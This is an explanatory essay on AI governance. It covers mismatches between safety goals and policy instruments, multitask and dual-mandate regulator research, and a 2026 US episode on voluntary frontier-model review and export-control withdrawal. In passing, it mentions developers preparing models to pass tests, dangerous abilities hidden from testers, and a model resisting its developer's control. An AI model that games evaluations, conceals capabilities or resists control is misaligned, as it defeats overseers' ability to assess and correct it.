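# Institutional incoherence in AI governance: safety goals and the instruments used to pursue them

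## What counts as a mismatch between goals and instruments

Critics accuse governments and AI companies of institutional incoherence in AI governance, meaning that they announce a safety goal and then rely on instruments that cannot reach it or that serve an opposing goal, such as rapid deployment. An instrument is any means of pursuing a goal, such as a ban, licence, audit, subsidy, purchase rule or voluntary agreement. Most of the useful vocabulary comes from economists and political scientists, who were arguing about the fit between goals and instruments decades before anyone asked the question about AI.

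The legal scholar Simon Chesterman wrote in Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* that "words and actions are running in opposite directions." The words were the guides and principles that companies began to publish around 2016, the national strategies that followed, and the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO's member states adopted unanimously in 2021. Meanwhile, companies were releasing more powerful products at a faster pace and shrinking or sidelining their safety teams. Chesterman blamed three things. First, power over AI had moved into private hands. Academic institutions released most machine-learning models in 2014, but in 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. Second, most governments feared that strict rules would drive innovation elsewhere. Third, the international system for handling cross-border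 problems was working badly, as it had on climate. As a result, the more leverage a party had over AI, the less interest it had in regulating it.

This is a fair picture of the whole field but too loose as a charge against anyone in particular. When UNESCO's members recommend caution and a company in California ships a product, nobody has contradicted themselves; UNESCO has no authority over the company. For a charge of incoherence to hold, the goal and the instrument must belong to the same government, company or set of rules.

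Many current disputes are about frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of ability available at the time, and about pre-release review, in which government or outside experts test a model before its developer releases it. Review is a useful example because the testing used to find dangers also delays the model's release.

### Three tests and three faults

Governments usually use several instruments at once. Howlett and Rayner (2013), in *Patching vs Packaging in Policy Formulation*, describe three tests that students of policy design apply to the whole mix, each of which identifies a different fault. The goals should be coherent, meaning that they can coexist without contradiction. The instruments should be consistent, meaning that they reinforce rather than undermine one another. The goals and instruments together should be congruent, meaning that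 they push in the same direction.

One kind of incoherence is a goal conflict, in which the instruments in use cannot fully achieve two stated goals at once. Checking an AI system for racial bias requires demographic data on the people it judges, but under the privacy principle of data minimisation, an agency should hold as little of that data as it can. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) reports that 21 of 25 US federal agencies cited data problems as an obstacle when a presidential order required them to assess the equity of their work. Sometimes legislators assign conflicting goals to the same agency, such as promoting an industry and restraining it.

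An instrument conflict is a failure of consistency in which two instruments undo each other's effects. For example, a government might tax energy-hungry computing to cut AI's emissions while subsidising computing to help smaller developers enter the market. Guha and colleagues mention both measures as sensible answers to separate concerns, but if one government adopted both, the subsidy would offset the tax.

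The third fault, goal-instrument mismatch, is a failure of congruence, meaning that the instrument could not reach its stated goal even if it worked as designed. Guha and colleagues give the example of differential privacy, a mathematical method that protects people by adding statistical noise to their data. The level of protection depends on two numbers that the engineer sets, and large values give effectively no protection. If a rule requires differential privacy but leaves the settings open, every firm can comply, using software that works correctly, without making anyone's data safer.

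Howlett and Rayner trace such faults to the way policies grow. In what they call layering, a government adds new goals and instruments without removing the old ones, which typically leaves it with incoherent goals and inconsistent instruments. In conversion, it keeps the old instruments but uses them for a new goal, which risks incongruence. In drift, it deliberately leaves the policy alone while the world around it changes. Del Rio and Howlett (2013) say in *Beyond the “Tinbergen Rule” in Policy Design* that the resulting muddles are very common, and that many policy mixes developed without any conscious overall design.

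In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) attribute incoherence in AI governance to the analogies policymakers use. Policymakers treat AI by turns as a product, a platform, infrastructure or an engine of growth, and each analogy brings its own kind of rule. Their leading example of a contradiction is that export controls keep advanced computing from adversaries while domestic safety rules fail to reduce the catastrophic risks of the same capabilities. It is not obvious which of the three faults this is. Neither measure undoes the other, and a government could consistently believe that the danger lies in who holds the chips. The example is a fault only if officials have said they mean to prevent catastrophe wherever it starts, in which case the domestic rules are mismatched to that goal. Layering would produce the same patchwork of rules even if policymakers were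 not confused about the nature of AI, so the patchwork is weak evidence for the theory about analogies.

Howlett and Rayner, who use these three tests, acknowledge that only limited empirical evidence supported the older design principles, including these, and that long-lived policies often do badly on all three. If most policies fail the tests, failing them does not by itself show that a policy is unusually bad.

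### The regulatory alignment problem

In AI research, the "alignment problem" is the worry that an AI system may not advance human goals and values. Guha and colleagues, most of them lawyers and computer scientists at Stanford, apply the term to AI regulation. In their account, society holds a value, a regulator writes an objective to serve it, and firms then behave in whatever way meets the objective. A failure at any of these steps is a regulatory mismatch, or "vertical misalignment". A value conflict, or "horizontal misalignment", is a clash between two values that remains even when there is no mismatch in how either is pursued. One of their examples is the clash between international competitiveness and trustworthy AI, because measures to speed up development work against safeguards that slow it down.

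The 80% rule shows how a method can meet an objective while undermining the value behind it. Guidance from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission treats selecting a protected group at less than 80% of the majority group's rate as a warning sign of discrimination. Here the value is fairness and the objective is the 80% figure. Developers commonly meet the figure by deleting data that correlate strongly with race or sex. If the deleted data were also the best predictor of job performance, the system meets the objective but judges everyone less accurately, and arguably less fairly.

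In another example, they argue that restricting large open language models may not keep knowledge of bioweapons from spreading, because an adversary can turn to smaller or proprietary models. They add that the extra risk from language models was unclear, since Wikipedia offered pointers much like those that chatbots had given students in a well-known classroom exercise. That comparison involved chatbots from 2023, so it does not show how much risk the models of 2026 add. The argument about substitutes does not depend on the comparison, because restricting one route does little if others stay open, however dangerous the knowledge is.

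Regulatory mismatch is a wider category than goal-instrument mismatch. Guha and colleagues count any measure without a substantial likelihood of reducing the harm, including measures that fail because nobody yet knows how to carry them out, such as requiring reliable watermarks for AI-written text. A watermark law might fail because the watermarks don't work, whereas the differential privacy rule fails even when everything works as intended. Better engineering might therefore rescue the watermark law, but the differential privacy rule would have to be redrafted. Guha and colleagues also set political feasibility aside, though they concede that real designs may reflect an effort to get something useful but imperfect past political constraints.

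### Tinbergen's rule

Economists normally take the policy settings as known and work out what the economy will do. In *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen (1952) reversed this by fixing the results the government wants and solving for the settings. *The theory of economic policy* (Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett, 2011) states that a solution requires at least as many instruments as independent targets, and that the instruments must be linearly independent.

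Suppose a government has two targets, y₁ = a·x₁ + b·x₂ and y₂ = c·x₁ + d·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the settings of its two instruments. It can hit any pair of target values as long as ad − bc is not zero. If ad − bc is zero, x₂ moves the two targets in the same proportion as x₁ does, so the two instruments act as one and the government can hit both targets only by luck.

This example applies the rule to pre-release review, using invented numbers. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and a review lasting t days finds it with probability 1 − exp(−t/20). The government has promised a 95% chance of finding such abilities, and has promised developers that no review will last longer than 30 days. Its only instrument is the length of the review.

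A 95% chance of finding the ability requires exp(−t/20) = 0.05, so t = 20 × ln 20, or about 60 days, which breaks the promise to developers. If the review stops at 30 days, the chance is 1 − exp(−1.5), or about 78%, too low to keep the promise to the public. No choice of t keeps both promises, even if the officials are competent and sincere.

Now let the government double the testers' speed, with more staff or better tools. The 20 in the formula becomes 10, and the time for a 95% chance falls to 10 × ln 20, about 30 days. Both promises hold. Speed is a true second instrument, because it raises the chance of detection without adding delay. A power to extend the review would not have helped, since it is only more of the first instrument. (The formula is not linear, but it becomes so in logarithms. Writing p for the chance of detection and s for the testers' speed, ln(−ln(1 − p)) = ln s + ln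 t, while the logarithm of the delay is just ln t. The determinant is then 1 or −1, depending on the order of the terms, and not zero.)

The example makes the rule look better than it is. It assumes that somebody can supply the extra speed, and that testers will eventually find the ability, though they might never find a well-hidden one. It also assumes that developers don't change their behaviour in response. Acocella and colleagues recall the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 objection that private parties anticipate a policy and change their behaviour, so the equations the government relied on no longer hold. Similarly, a developer who knows the tests can prepare a model for them.

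The best-known version of the rule, one tool for each goal, is harder to defend than the algebra behind it. Del Rio and Howlett argue that this maxim is of little use outside the simplest cases, and point out that Tinbergen expected governments to need supplementary tools to control side effects. Their criticism does not refute the algebraic result that a government with fewer independent instruments than targets will generally miss at least one target.

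Acocella and colleagues extend the reasoning to several players who want different values of the same variable, a situation that fits institutions rather well. If one player has enough instruments to control the variable, another player without enough of them cannot shift it. If both have enough and they disagree, the game has no equilibrium, because the variable cannot take two values at once. Suppose a commerce department insists on 30-day reviews and a security agency insists on 60-day reviews. Either one of them decides and the other's policy has no effect, or the dispute has no settled outcome.

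### Trade-offs, capture, thin budgets and foreign rules

Without spending more, the government in the example can announce that it will accept a 78% chance of detection in return for shorter reviews. This trade-off, a declared choice to accept less of one goal for more of another, is not incoherent. Acocella and colleagues credit the economist Henri Theil with the formal version, in which the policymaker minimises a total loss instead of pursuing fixed targets.

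Theil's method can quantify the trade-off between safety and speed. Let H be the expected harm of releasing the model with no review, measured in days of delay. A review of t days then leaves a total loss of H·exp(−t/20) + t, which is smallest at t = 20 × ln(H/20). The best length is 30 days if H is about 90 and 60 days if H is about 400. A government that defends the 30-day limit as a trade-off is in effect accepting an H of about 90, which gives critics much more to dispute than a promise of full safety and full speed.

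Industry capture differs from a mismatch between goals and instruments because it concerns whose interests a rule serves. A captured regime can be coherent if its goals are weak and its weak instruments achieve them. Chesterman's essay suggests that the largest companies call for regulation partly because they hope for favourable rules that raise their competitors' costs. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) describes firms deploying ostensibly protective technologies that also steer oversight towards voluntary standards controlled by industry. According to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, the vast majority of efforts in the name of safety have been voluntary and led by industry, with companies such as Scale AI helping to set testing standards at the British and American safety institutes.

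All of that is consistent with capture, but one would also expect it if governments lacked the knowledge. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a Stanford HAI policy brief by Guha's group, warns that only a few private, self-interested actors know about the risks, and that legislators depend on them for expertise. To show capture, a critic needs evidence about who drafted the rule and who gained from it. A mismatch cannot provide that evidence, though it may be a reason to look for it.

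A lack of money or staff is easier to distinguish from a mismatch. If the instrument would reach the goal once the agency had the budget it asked for, the instrument suits the goal and the agency lacks resources. Such shortages do occur. Guha and colleagues, for example, cite a count in which fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs entered public service in 2022. The distinction is less clear when a legislature imposes a duty year after year and never funds it, because the missing budget eventually becomes part of the policy.

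Differences between countries do not count as mismatches either. If one government bans a use of AI and another pays for it, developers face contradictory rules, but each government may be following its own goals. The policy would be incoherent only if the same government did both. Chesterman explains much of the variation between countries by circumstance: small jurisdictions mostly follow rules that others make, while the European Union and China are large or single-minded enough to impose tough controls.

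### Decoupling and the levels of evidence

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists Meyer and Rowan argued that many organisations adopt formal structures because society expects them to. These structures bring legitimacy and resources, and organisations protect the structures by letting daily work diverge from them. This lasting gap between formal policy and practice is called decoupling. An AI company that publishes a testing policy and then skips the tests would be an example.

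Bromley and Powell argue in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* that a less noticed form, means-ends decoupling, has become more common and matters more. The organisation does what its policy requires, but the practice fails to produce the intended result. The AI company runs every test on its list, but the tests do not predict what the model does in use. Where the link between means and ends is hard to see, Bromley and Powell expect internal structures to grow more complex, reform to continue without end, and resources often to be diverted from the organisation's core goals.

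In *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022) reviewed research on both forms. In one study, the British police service adopted part-time working but saw only a marginal rise in part-time posts. In another, a research consortium put substantial resources into a joint project but missed its goal. The review also suggests that the first form can turn into the second when closer outside monitoring forces an organisation to implement a policy it had ignored, and the gap reappears between the practice and the goal. If that is right, stricter audits would stop AI companies from skipping tests but leave useless tests in place.

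Goal-instrument mismatch is one cause of means-ends decoupling. A critic can allege a mismatch from the text of a rule before anyone has obeyed it, whereas researchers find decoupling afterwards, by observation. The type of evidence behind a claim therefore matters. It may concern outputs (the rules a government or company made), behaviour (what the regulated parties then did) or harm (the damage that occurred). Maor and Howlett draw a related distinction between "effort-based" and "effect-based" analyses of instrument mixes. Most accusations of incoherence rest on outputs because anyone can read a law, while studying behaviour requires access and evidence of harm takes time to emerge.

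A mismatch on paper between goals and instruments can last for years without causing harm. Guha and colleagues recall that in 2010 commentators feared amateurs would soon use synthetic biology to build pathogens at home, and some called for urgent regulation. The disasters did not come, and a later study by the Wilson Center found that most of the amateurs were still learning the basics. Companies may also do more than a weak rule requires, or another law may cover the gap. Some scholars even defend vague or contradictory aims as useful in themselves.

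A clean record is equally weak evidence that an instrument is sound. If one model in 20 has a dangerous ability, the invented 30-day review with slow testers, which misses the ability 22% of the time, lets about one model in 90 through with it undetected. With fast testers, about one in 400 gets through. Over a dozen reviews, the slow testers have an 87% chance of missing nothing, and the fast testers a 97% chance. Twelve reviews without a known miss therefore tell an observer almost nothing about which testers the government employs. Even a miss does no damage until somebody uses the ability.

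## Agencies that both promoted and policed an industry

Nuclear power and offshore oil have been regulated for decades, in several cases by an agency with a dual mandate to both promote the industry and restrain it. The histories of these agencies offer more evidence on results than any AI regulator can yet. Most of that evidence is about how well the agencies met their goals, with very little about accidents.

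### Three agencies that governments took apart

The US Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and keeping it safe. Through the 1960s and early 1970s, critics alleged that its safety programmes were too weak to prevent a disaster or to limit the harm from a meltdown. Congress split the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, giving regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and promotion to the Energy Research and Development Administration.

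The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Department of the Interior, leased the seabed to oil companies, regulated their drilling, and collected the government's share of the proceeds. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, and roughly 4.9 million barrels of oil spilled into the Gulf of Mexico. A month later Ken Salazar, the Secretary of the Interior, announced that he would divide the agency because its missions conflicted. By October 2011 three bodies had replaced it, one for revenue, one for leasing and one for safety.

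Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. After the meltdown at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, critics blamed this arrangement for the agency's leniency toward plant operators. The government moved nuclear safety regulation out of the ministry and, in September 2012, opened an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority attached to the Environment Ministry.

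Carrigan (2012) pointed out in *Structured to Fail?* that in each of these episodes, politicians blamed the regulator's failings on a conflict between its two jobs and then separated the jobs. This remedy makes sense if promoting an industry leads an agency to neglect policing it, and economists have a model of how that could happen.

### Counted work and uncounted work

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published their multitask model in 1991. In it, an employer wants two kinds of work from one employee but cannot observe the effort that goes into each, t₁ and t₂. The employer sees only two signals, x₁ and x₂, each equal to the corresponding effort plus random error, and pays a wage of a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, where a is a fixed salary and the b's are bonus rates. The employee dislikes risk, so the employer must pay extra to compensate for a bonus tied to a very noisy signal. If nobody can measure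 the second kind of work, the best bonus rate for it is zero.

The employee adds hours to each job until the bonus for one more hour only just makes up for the added strain. If time spent on one job makes the other more tiring, a bonus for the first leads the employee to put less effort into the second.

Suppose an inspector spends t₁ hours a day on drilling permits and t₂ hours looking for hazards (all the numbers here are invented). The agency can count the permits issued, about one an hour, but not the hazards a more careful inspector would have found. The inspector takes some pride in the job and will do a fair amount of either task without a bonus. The inspector's dislike of working one more hour is t₁ + t₂/2 − 6 for permits and t₂ + t₁/2 − 6 for hazards. With no bonus, the inspector stops when both values reach zero, at four hours on each task.

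Now the agency adds a bonus of 3 per permit. The inspector stops when the burden of another hour on permits is 3 and the burden of another hour on hazards is still zero. The inspector therefore spends eight hours on permits, twice as many as before, and two on hazards, half as many. Permits have doubled and the working day has grown from eight hours to ten, so a manager who judges by visible effort will think the bonus a success. But if an hour spent on hazards is worth three spent on permits, the value of the day's work has dropped from 16 to 14.

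The agency could drop the bonus for permits. Holmström and Milgrom used this reasoning to explain why so many employers pay a flat salary even where they could reward some measurable part of the job. Or the agency could assign permits and inspections to different people, so that the bonus would not draw inspectors away from inspecting, which is the argument for breaking up an agency. Government rewards are seldom cash, but a bigger budget, a promotion or a friendly hearing in Congress can have the same effect.

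If this is what goes wrong in mixed agencies, their promoting work should look healthy and their policing work should look poor.

### How mixed agencies scored

Carrigan tested the wider claim, that regulators with other duties perform worse, using ratings from the Program Assessment Rating Tool. The White House budget office used this tool to rate nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. Carrigan matched 1,062 programmes to 144 agencies and used only the results section of each rating, which made up half of the official grade. Carrigan then averaged these scores for each agency, giving more weight to better-funded programmes, to produce a single score out of 100. An agency counted as mixed if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another type, so the group includes many agencies without a dual mandate.

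| Type of agency | Number | Mean results score |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.30 |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.20 |
| Mixed | 38 | 47.90 |

Mixed agencies scored 9.04 points below all the others taken together. If mixing made no difference, a gap that large would turn up less than 2% of the time. (A Cato Institute review of the book puts mixed agencies 32% below pure regulators and 17% below non-regulators. Those percentages seem to use the lower score as the base. On the dissertation's means, the shortfalls are 24% and 15%.)

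Funding or politics might have explained the gap, so Carrigan ran regressions to control for them. With controls for an agency's funding and experts' ratings of its political leaning, mixed agencies scored 9.50 points lower (standard error 3.62). The second regression dropped political leaning and gave each government department its own baseline, which in effect compares agencies within the same department. The estimated difference was 9.49 points (standard error 4.14). Carrigan describes this as a 20% difference for the average mixed agency. The estimate is imprecise, since the second regression is compatible with a difference of anywhere from about 1 point to about 18.

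The causation could run the other way, with poor performance leading politicians to change an agency's structure. Carrigan answers that the famous break-ups came after the ratings ended. Any earlier break-up of a bad mixed agency would have removed a low score from the mixed group and made the gap look smaller than it was. This is fair, but the data still compare different agencies over the same period and do not follow any agency through a split.

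The ratings have a political tilt, since agencies with more conservative leanings scored higher under President George W. Bush's budget office. Being more conservative by about the difference between the Department of Labor and the Department of the Interior went with a score some 11 points higher, a gap larger than the apparent penalty for mixing. The tilt would bias the main result only if it were correlated with mixing, and the department baselines should remove much of it.

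More surprisingly, regulatory programmes in mixed agencies scored about as poorly as the agencies' other programmes, averaging 49.00 against 48.23. If the agencies had been neglecting regulation in favour of promotion, their other programmes should have scored well above the regulatory ones. This weakens the multitask model but does not rule it out. The budget office rated programmes against goals that had been written down and tracked, so the ratings might not have reflected neglect of work that cannot be counted.

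Carrigan also asked whether mixing programmes of any kind does the damage. Of six other types of programme, only services that federal staff deliver directly were associated with a clearly lower score when an agency combined them with something else. Carrigan took this as a sign that regulators have a particular difficulty. But the contrast is not sharp. Combining loan programmes with others was associated with a fall of 7.7 points, and combining block grants with others with a fall of 7.1. Those estimates are close to the 9.5 for regulators, though they are too noisy to rule out chance.

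### Staff who don't know which job comes first

Many writers on public administration expect mixed agencies to fail because their staff lose track of what matters most. Carrigan looked for evidence of this in two surveys of federal employees, from 2006 and 2008, each with more than 200,000 replies. One item asked employees whether they agreed with the statement "I know how my work relates to the agency's goals and priorities."

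In mixed agencies, 29.1% of staff strongly agreed, compared with 32.3% in other agencies. Clarity was associated with better ratings. An agency scored about four points higher when its share of staff who strongly agreed was 7.1 percentage points (one standard deviation) larger.

But clarity explains only a small part of the problem. When Carrigan added it to the first regression, the loss from mixing fell from 9.50 points to 8.19, or about 14%. In the regression with department baselines, adding clarity left the loss almost unchanged at 9.49. A single survey question is an imprecise measure of confusion, and errors in it could hide some of the effect, though two other versions of the measure gave similar results.

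In *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, Carrigan (2018) found that agencies with more programmes perform worse, largely because their staff are more likely to have to support and restrain the same target. Such conflicts leave staff less certain of the agency's priorities, which helps explain the weaker results. The Social Security Administration, for example, had long advocated for the people it paid. When it began judging disability claims in the late 1970s, its staff came into conflict with their own clients.

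This is closer to the dual mandate than the 2012 comparison was. An agency that pays farmers and inspects factories has two missions, but it can be friendly to one group and strict with the other. The Atomic Energy Commission had to be friendly and strict with the same power companies, much as the EU's AI Office now supports AI developers and enforces rules on them. If the 2018 result is right, reformers should care less about how many missions an agency has than about whether two of them apply to the same companies.

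### A second look at the Minerals Management Service

Carrigan spent two chapters of the dissertation on MMS and ended up doubting the diagnosis that had led Salazar to abolish it.

MMS was itself meant to fix a problem of divided responsibility. Before 1982, the Bureau of Land Management leased the seabed, while the US Geological Survey supervised the leases and collected the royalties. Under this arrangement, companies took oil without reporting it, and by one official estimate the government was losing several hundred million dollars a year. A House committee complained that the division "often caused problems of neglect, duplication, and turf wars." Interior Secretary James Watt created MMS to bring the offshore work together.

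Two possible conflicts remained inside the new agency, and the evidence on them differs considerably. The first was between revenue and safety. More production meant more revenue, so critics supposed that the revenue staff's interests had made inspectors more lenient, but the two groups barely met. Revenue staff worked mainly near Denver, and offshore staff worked mainly along the Gulf coast. In September 2008, Louisiana had 69% of the agency's engineers and investigators and 0.4% of its accountants and budget staff, while Colorado had 5% of the first group and 56% of the second.

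If anything, the agency's safety side hindered its revenue side. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, reported in 2008 that when oil companies corrected their production figures, offshore staff did not pass the corrections on to the staff checking royalties. Congress also spent far more time criticising the agency's revenue collection than its offshore work. Between 1986 and 2009, revenue was the main subject of 34 GAO reports, and offshore energy was the main subject of seven. If the agency had been sacrificing safety to revenue, it should have been better at collecting revenue.

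Congress let MMS keep some of the rent that oil companies paid on leases that were not yet producing. Critics implied that this rewarded the agency for going easy on the companies, but approving drilling permits too readily would have reduced the agency's income, and Congress fixed the total in advance anyway.

Government investigators found that staff had accepted gifts, trips and parties from oil companies, and two admitted to sexual relationships with industry contacts. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster*, an account of a seminar Carrigan gave on the research, reports his argument that this behaviour occurred largely in the revenue unit. The worst of it did, but investigators also found that staff at one of the five district offices overseeing drilling in the Gulf had gone on hunting and fishing trips with the companies they oversaw, a practice that ended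 in 2007.

The second conflict, between leasing and safety, is harder to dismiss. Watt had put both jobs in the same division, with no separation between them, so that a single environmental study could serve both. After the spill, some of the agency's scientists complained that managers had routinely overruled their warnings about drilling. The agency had also been discussing safety management systems with the industry since 1991, but these became compulsory only after the agency was broken up in 2010.

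Carrigan does not deny that MMS may have neglected safety, but he argues that politicians, more than the agency's structure, decided which of its jobs took priority. In 1995 Congress waived royalties on new deep-water leases in much of the Gulf until they had produced substantial amounts of oil or gas. Over the next five years the average depth of oil production there increased by almost 18 feet a month, compared with less than four feet a month in the previous five. In 2006 Congress ordered the agency to offer 8.3 million acres for lease within a year, most of which had previously been off limits. Congressional hearings on offshore regulation fell from 21 in the agency's first 13 years to one in the next 15.

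Public opinion had moved the same way. In 1991, Gallup found that almost four times as many Americans put the environment ahead of economic growth as put growth first, but by early 2010 more put growth first.

This evidence gives stronger grounds for ruling out revenue collection as a cause of the safety failures than for ruling out leasing. Political pressure is also compatible with the multitask explanation, because somebody has to set an agency's rewards, and Congress was rewarding acres leased. A separate safety regulator would have faced the same Congress and the same voters, but would not have had its own leasing target to meet. It is impossible to tell from the history of one agency how much difference that would have made on the Deepwater Horizon.

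### When a split costs more than it gains

Splitting an agency's jobs can also separate people who may need to talk to each other. The Interior Department moved the revenue office out within months because it was already nearly independent. Separating leasing from safety took until October 2011 because the two shared much of their work. In its plan, the department conceded that they would still need to coordinate closely. Carrigan notes that the new arrangement closely resembles the one that failed before 1982.

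*Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015), a review of research on how governments organise regulators, explains that combining missions can blur an agency's goals and weaken its staff's motivation, but can also help it share information and avoid duplicated work. Managers can shift the balance without a change in the law, for instance by moving offices closer together or hiring people from a wider range of professions.

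*Clarity or collaboration* (2017) presents a formal model in which uncertainty about priorities harms an agency with several missions, but combining the missions can still be better than splitting them if the underlying tasks need coordination. In the model, coordination becomes more important when the uncertainty does more damage. The cases that seem most in need of a split may therefore also be the ones where a split would do the most harm.

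An agency can also stay whole and put one goal first. The US Forest Service, which has to protect wildlife as well as produce timber, prioritised timber and built its hiring and training around that choice, so its scattered rangers knew what to do. But Congress had presumably wanted the wildlife protected too, so this kind of clarity sacrifices one of the stated goals. Carrigan warns that an agency risks neglecting a goal when it favours another, and coordinating poorly when it separates the work.

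### What the ratings leave out about accidents

These scores record whether programmes met their goals in ordinary years, not the chance of a blowout or a meltdown. Most of the 144 agencies oversee nothing that could fail as badly as an oil well or a reactor. Carrigan accepts that the results cannot show whether any particular regulator's design caused a particular disaster, and that some disasters may be impossible to foresee. He expects poor regulatory performance to accompany failures caused by lax oversight, which is plausible, but the ratings do not test it.

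Accident records are also a poor guide to how well such an agency regulates. Offshore operations spilled almost 380,000 barrels of oil between 1965 and 1970 but only about 10,000 between 1992 and 1997. Apart from hurricane damage, spills stayed low for most of the following decade, even as production moved into deeper water. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated offshore drilling, won several government awards in the 1990s. Less than three weeks before the Deepwater Horizon exploded in 2010, President Obama remarked that "oil rigs today generally don't cause spills." The resulting spill released about 490 times as much oil as the whole industry had spilled offshore between 1992 and 1997.

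No one can judge the break-up of an agency that both promoted and policed an industry by whether another accident follows. The Three Mile Island reactor partly melted down in 1979, five years after Congress created a regulator with no duty to promote nuclear power, but the accident does not show that the split was useless.

### A dual mission for AI, and a regulator under pressure

The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, requires it to spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy and to ensure, so far as it can, that its help does not serve any military purpose. Simon Chesterman's book *We, the Robots?* (2021) proposed a similar agency for AI, in which countries would share the benefits of the technology and accept controls on its dangerous uses. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders also called for something like the IAEA, with powers to inspect the most advanced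 AI systems and require audits, but their proposal did not include helping countries use the technology.

That omission matters because promotion serves a different purpose at the IAEA than it did at the Atomic Energy Commission. Governments accept IAEA inspectors partly because they get access to civilian nuclear technology in return, so splitting the agency could weaken both promotion and inspection. It is less clear that a similar exchange would work for AI, since the countries and companies with the most advanced models need technical help the least.

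The agency's best-known failure was missing Iraq's secret weapons programme, which came to light after the Gulf War of 1991. Its inspectors had mostly been visiting sites that Iraq had declared, and in 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement giving inspectors wider access. This failure also does not fit the usual story about dual mandates very well, because limited powers explain it more simply than any enthusiasm for nuclear energy. It looks more like a mismatch between goals and instruments than a conflict between goals.

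In the United States, the separation that Congress made in 1974 has come under strain. Carrigan and Poole list the usual legal protections for an independent regulator: limits on removing its leaders, a multi-member board, fixed terms, partisan balance, and income from fees. The NRC has had all of these in some form. Carrigan and Poole also caution that these protections do not guarantee independence in practice, and that independence can make a regulator less accountable to the public.

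In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit their significant rules to the White House for review. In May he signed Executive Order 14300, which gave the commission at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor and required it to overhaul its regulations. The order set a goal of quadrupling US nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050, and named AI among the energy-intensive industries that nuclear power could supply. Another order, signed the same day, provided for treating AI data centres at Energy Department sites as critical defence facilities and powering them with reactors. In June Trump dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson.

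The NRC still does not build or sell reactors, so these changes have not recreated the Atomic Energy Commission. But licences issued within 18 months are easier to count than flaws that a longer review would have caught. A deadline may do no harm if the old reviews wasted time, as the industry has long complained. The same order required the commission to cut staff but allowed the teams that license new reactors to grow.

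## The United States in 2026: voluntary review of AI models and a compulsory withdrawal

No American agency licenses AI models the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on reviewing advanced models, with a clause disclaiming any mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that it needed a licence to let foreigners use its two newest models, and Anthropic withdrew both worldwide. The same administration took both steps in response to the same danger, that AI could help people break into computers, so it can reasonably be accused of incoherence.

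### The order of June 2

On the first day of his second term, President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The order included a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the scheme was meant to identify the kind of risk that alarmed Trump's officials in 2026.

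The alarm began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. The White House prepared an order asking developers to report advanced models before release, but in May Trump put off signing it, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. A few weeks later he signed Executive Order 14409, which Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* called a slimmed-down version.

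In section 1 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump credits America's lead partly to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation." He concedes that advanced AI raises new national security concerns, and promises to work with industry to put the best and most secure technology into use quickly. The declared policy is to promote innovation and security together by collaborating with companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

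Most of section 2 is about defending computer systems. For example, the Department of Homeland Security must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate.

Section 3, which covers the review of models, gave the agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmark is a set of tests that measures how good a model is at hacking, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models." Under the framework, a developer may ask whether a model still under development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

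The government's 30 days come before the partners receive the model, so the public has to wait for both. Trump did not set the length of the partners' turn. The draft he put off in May had reportedly allowed the government 90 days. With the slow testers in the invented example, cutting the review from 90 days to 30 would lower the chance of detection from 99% to 78%. The NSA's real testers may be much faster, in which case the cut would reduce detection only slightly. They are also looking only for hacking ability. A model would not be covered merely because it could help somebody make a biological weapon or resisted its developer's control.

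Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing new models.

The order is fairly coherent on paper. Trump wanted speed and security, and the order favors speed where they conflict, since a developer in a hurry can decline the review. But section 3 gives the government no power to act if a developer declines or if someone discovers a danger after release. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, quoted in Just Security, wrote that the order "drew the right map" but "stopped at the trailhead" because the framework was not binding.

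### The letter of June 12

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it, on national security grounds, to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5, its consumer model, and from Claude Mythos 5. The ban applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

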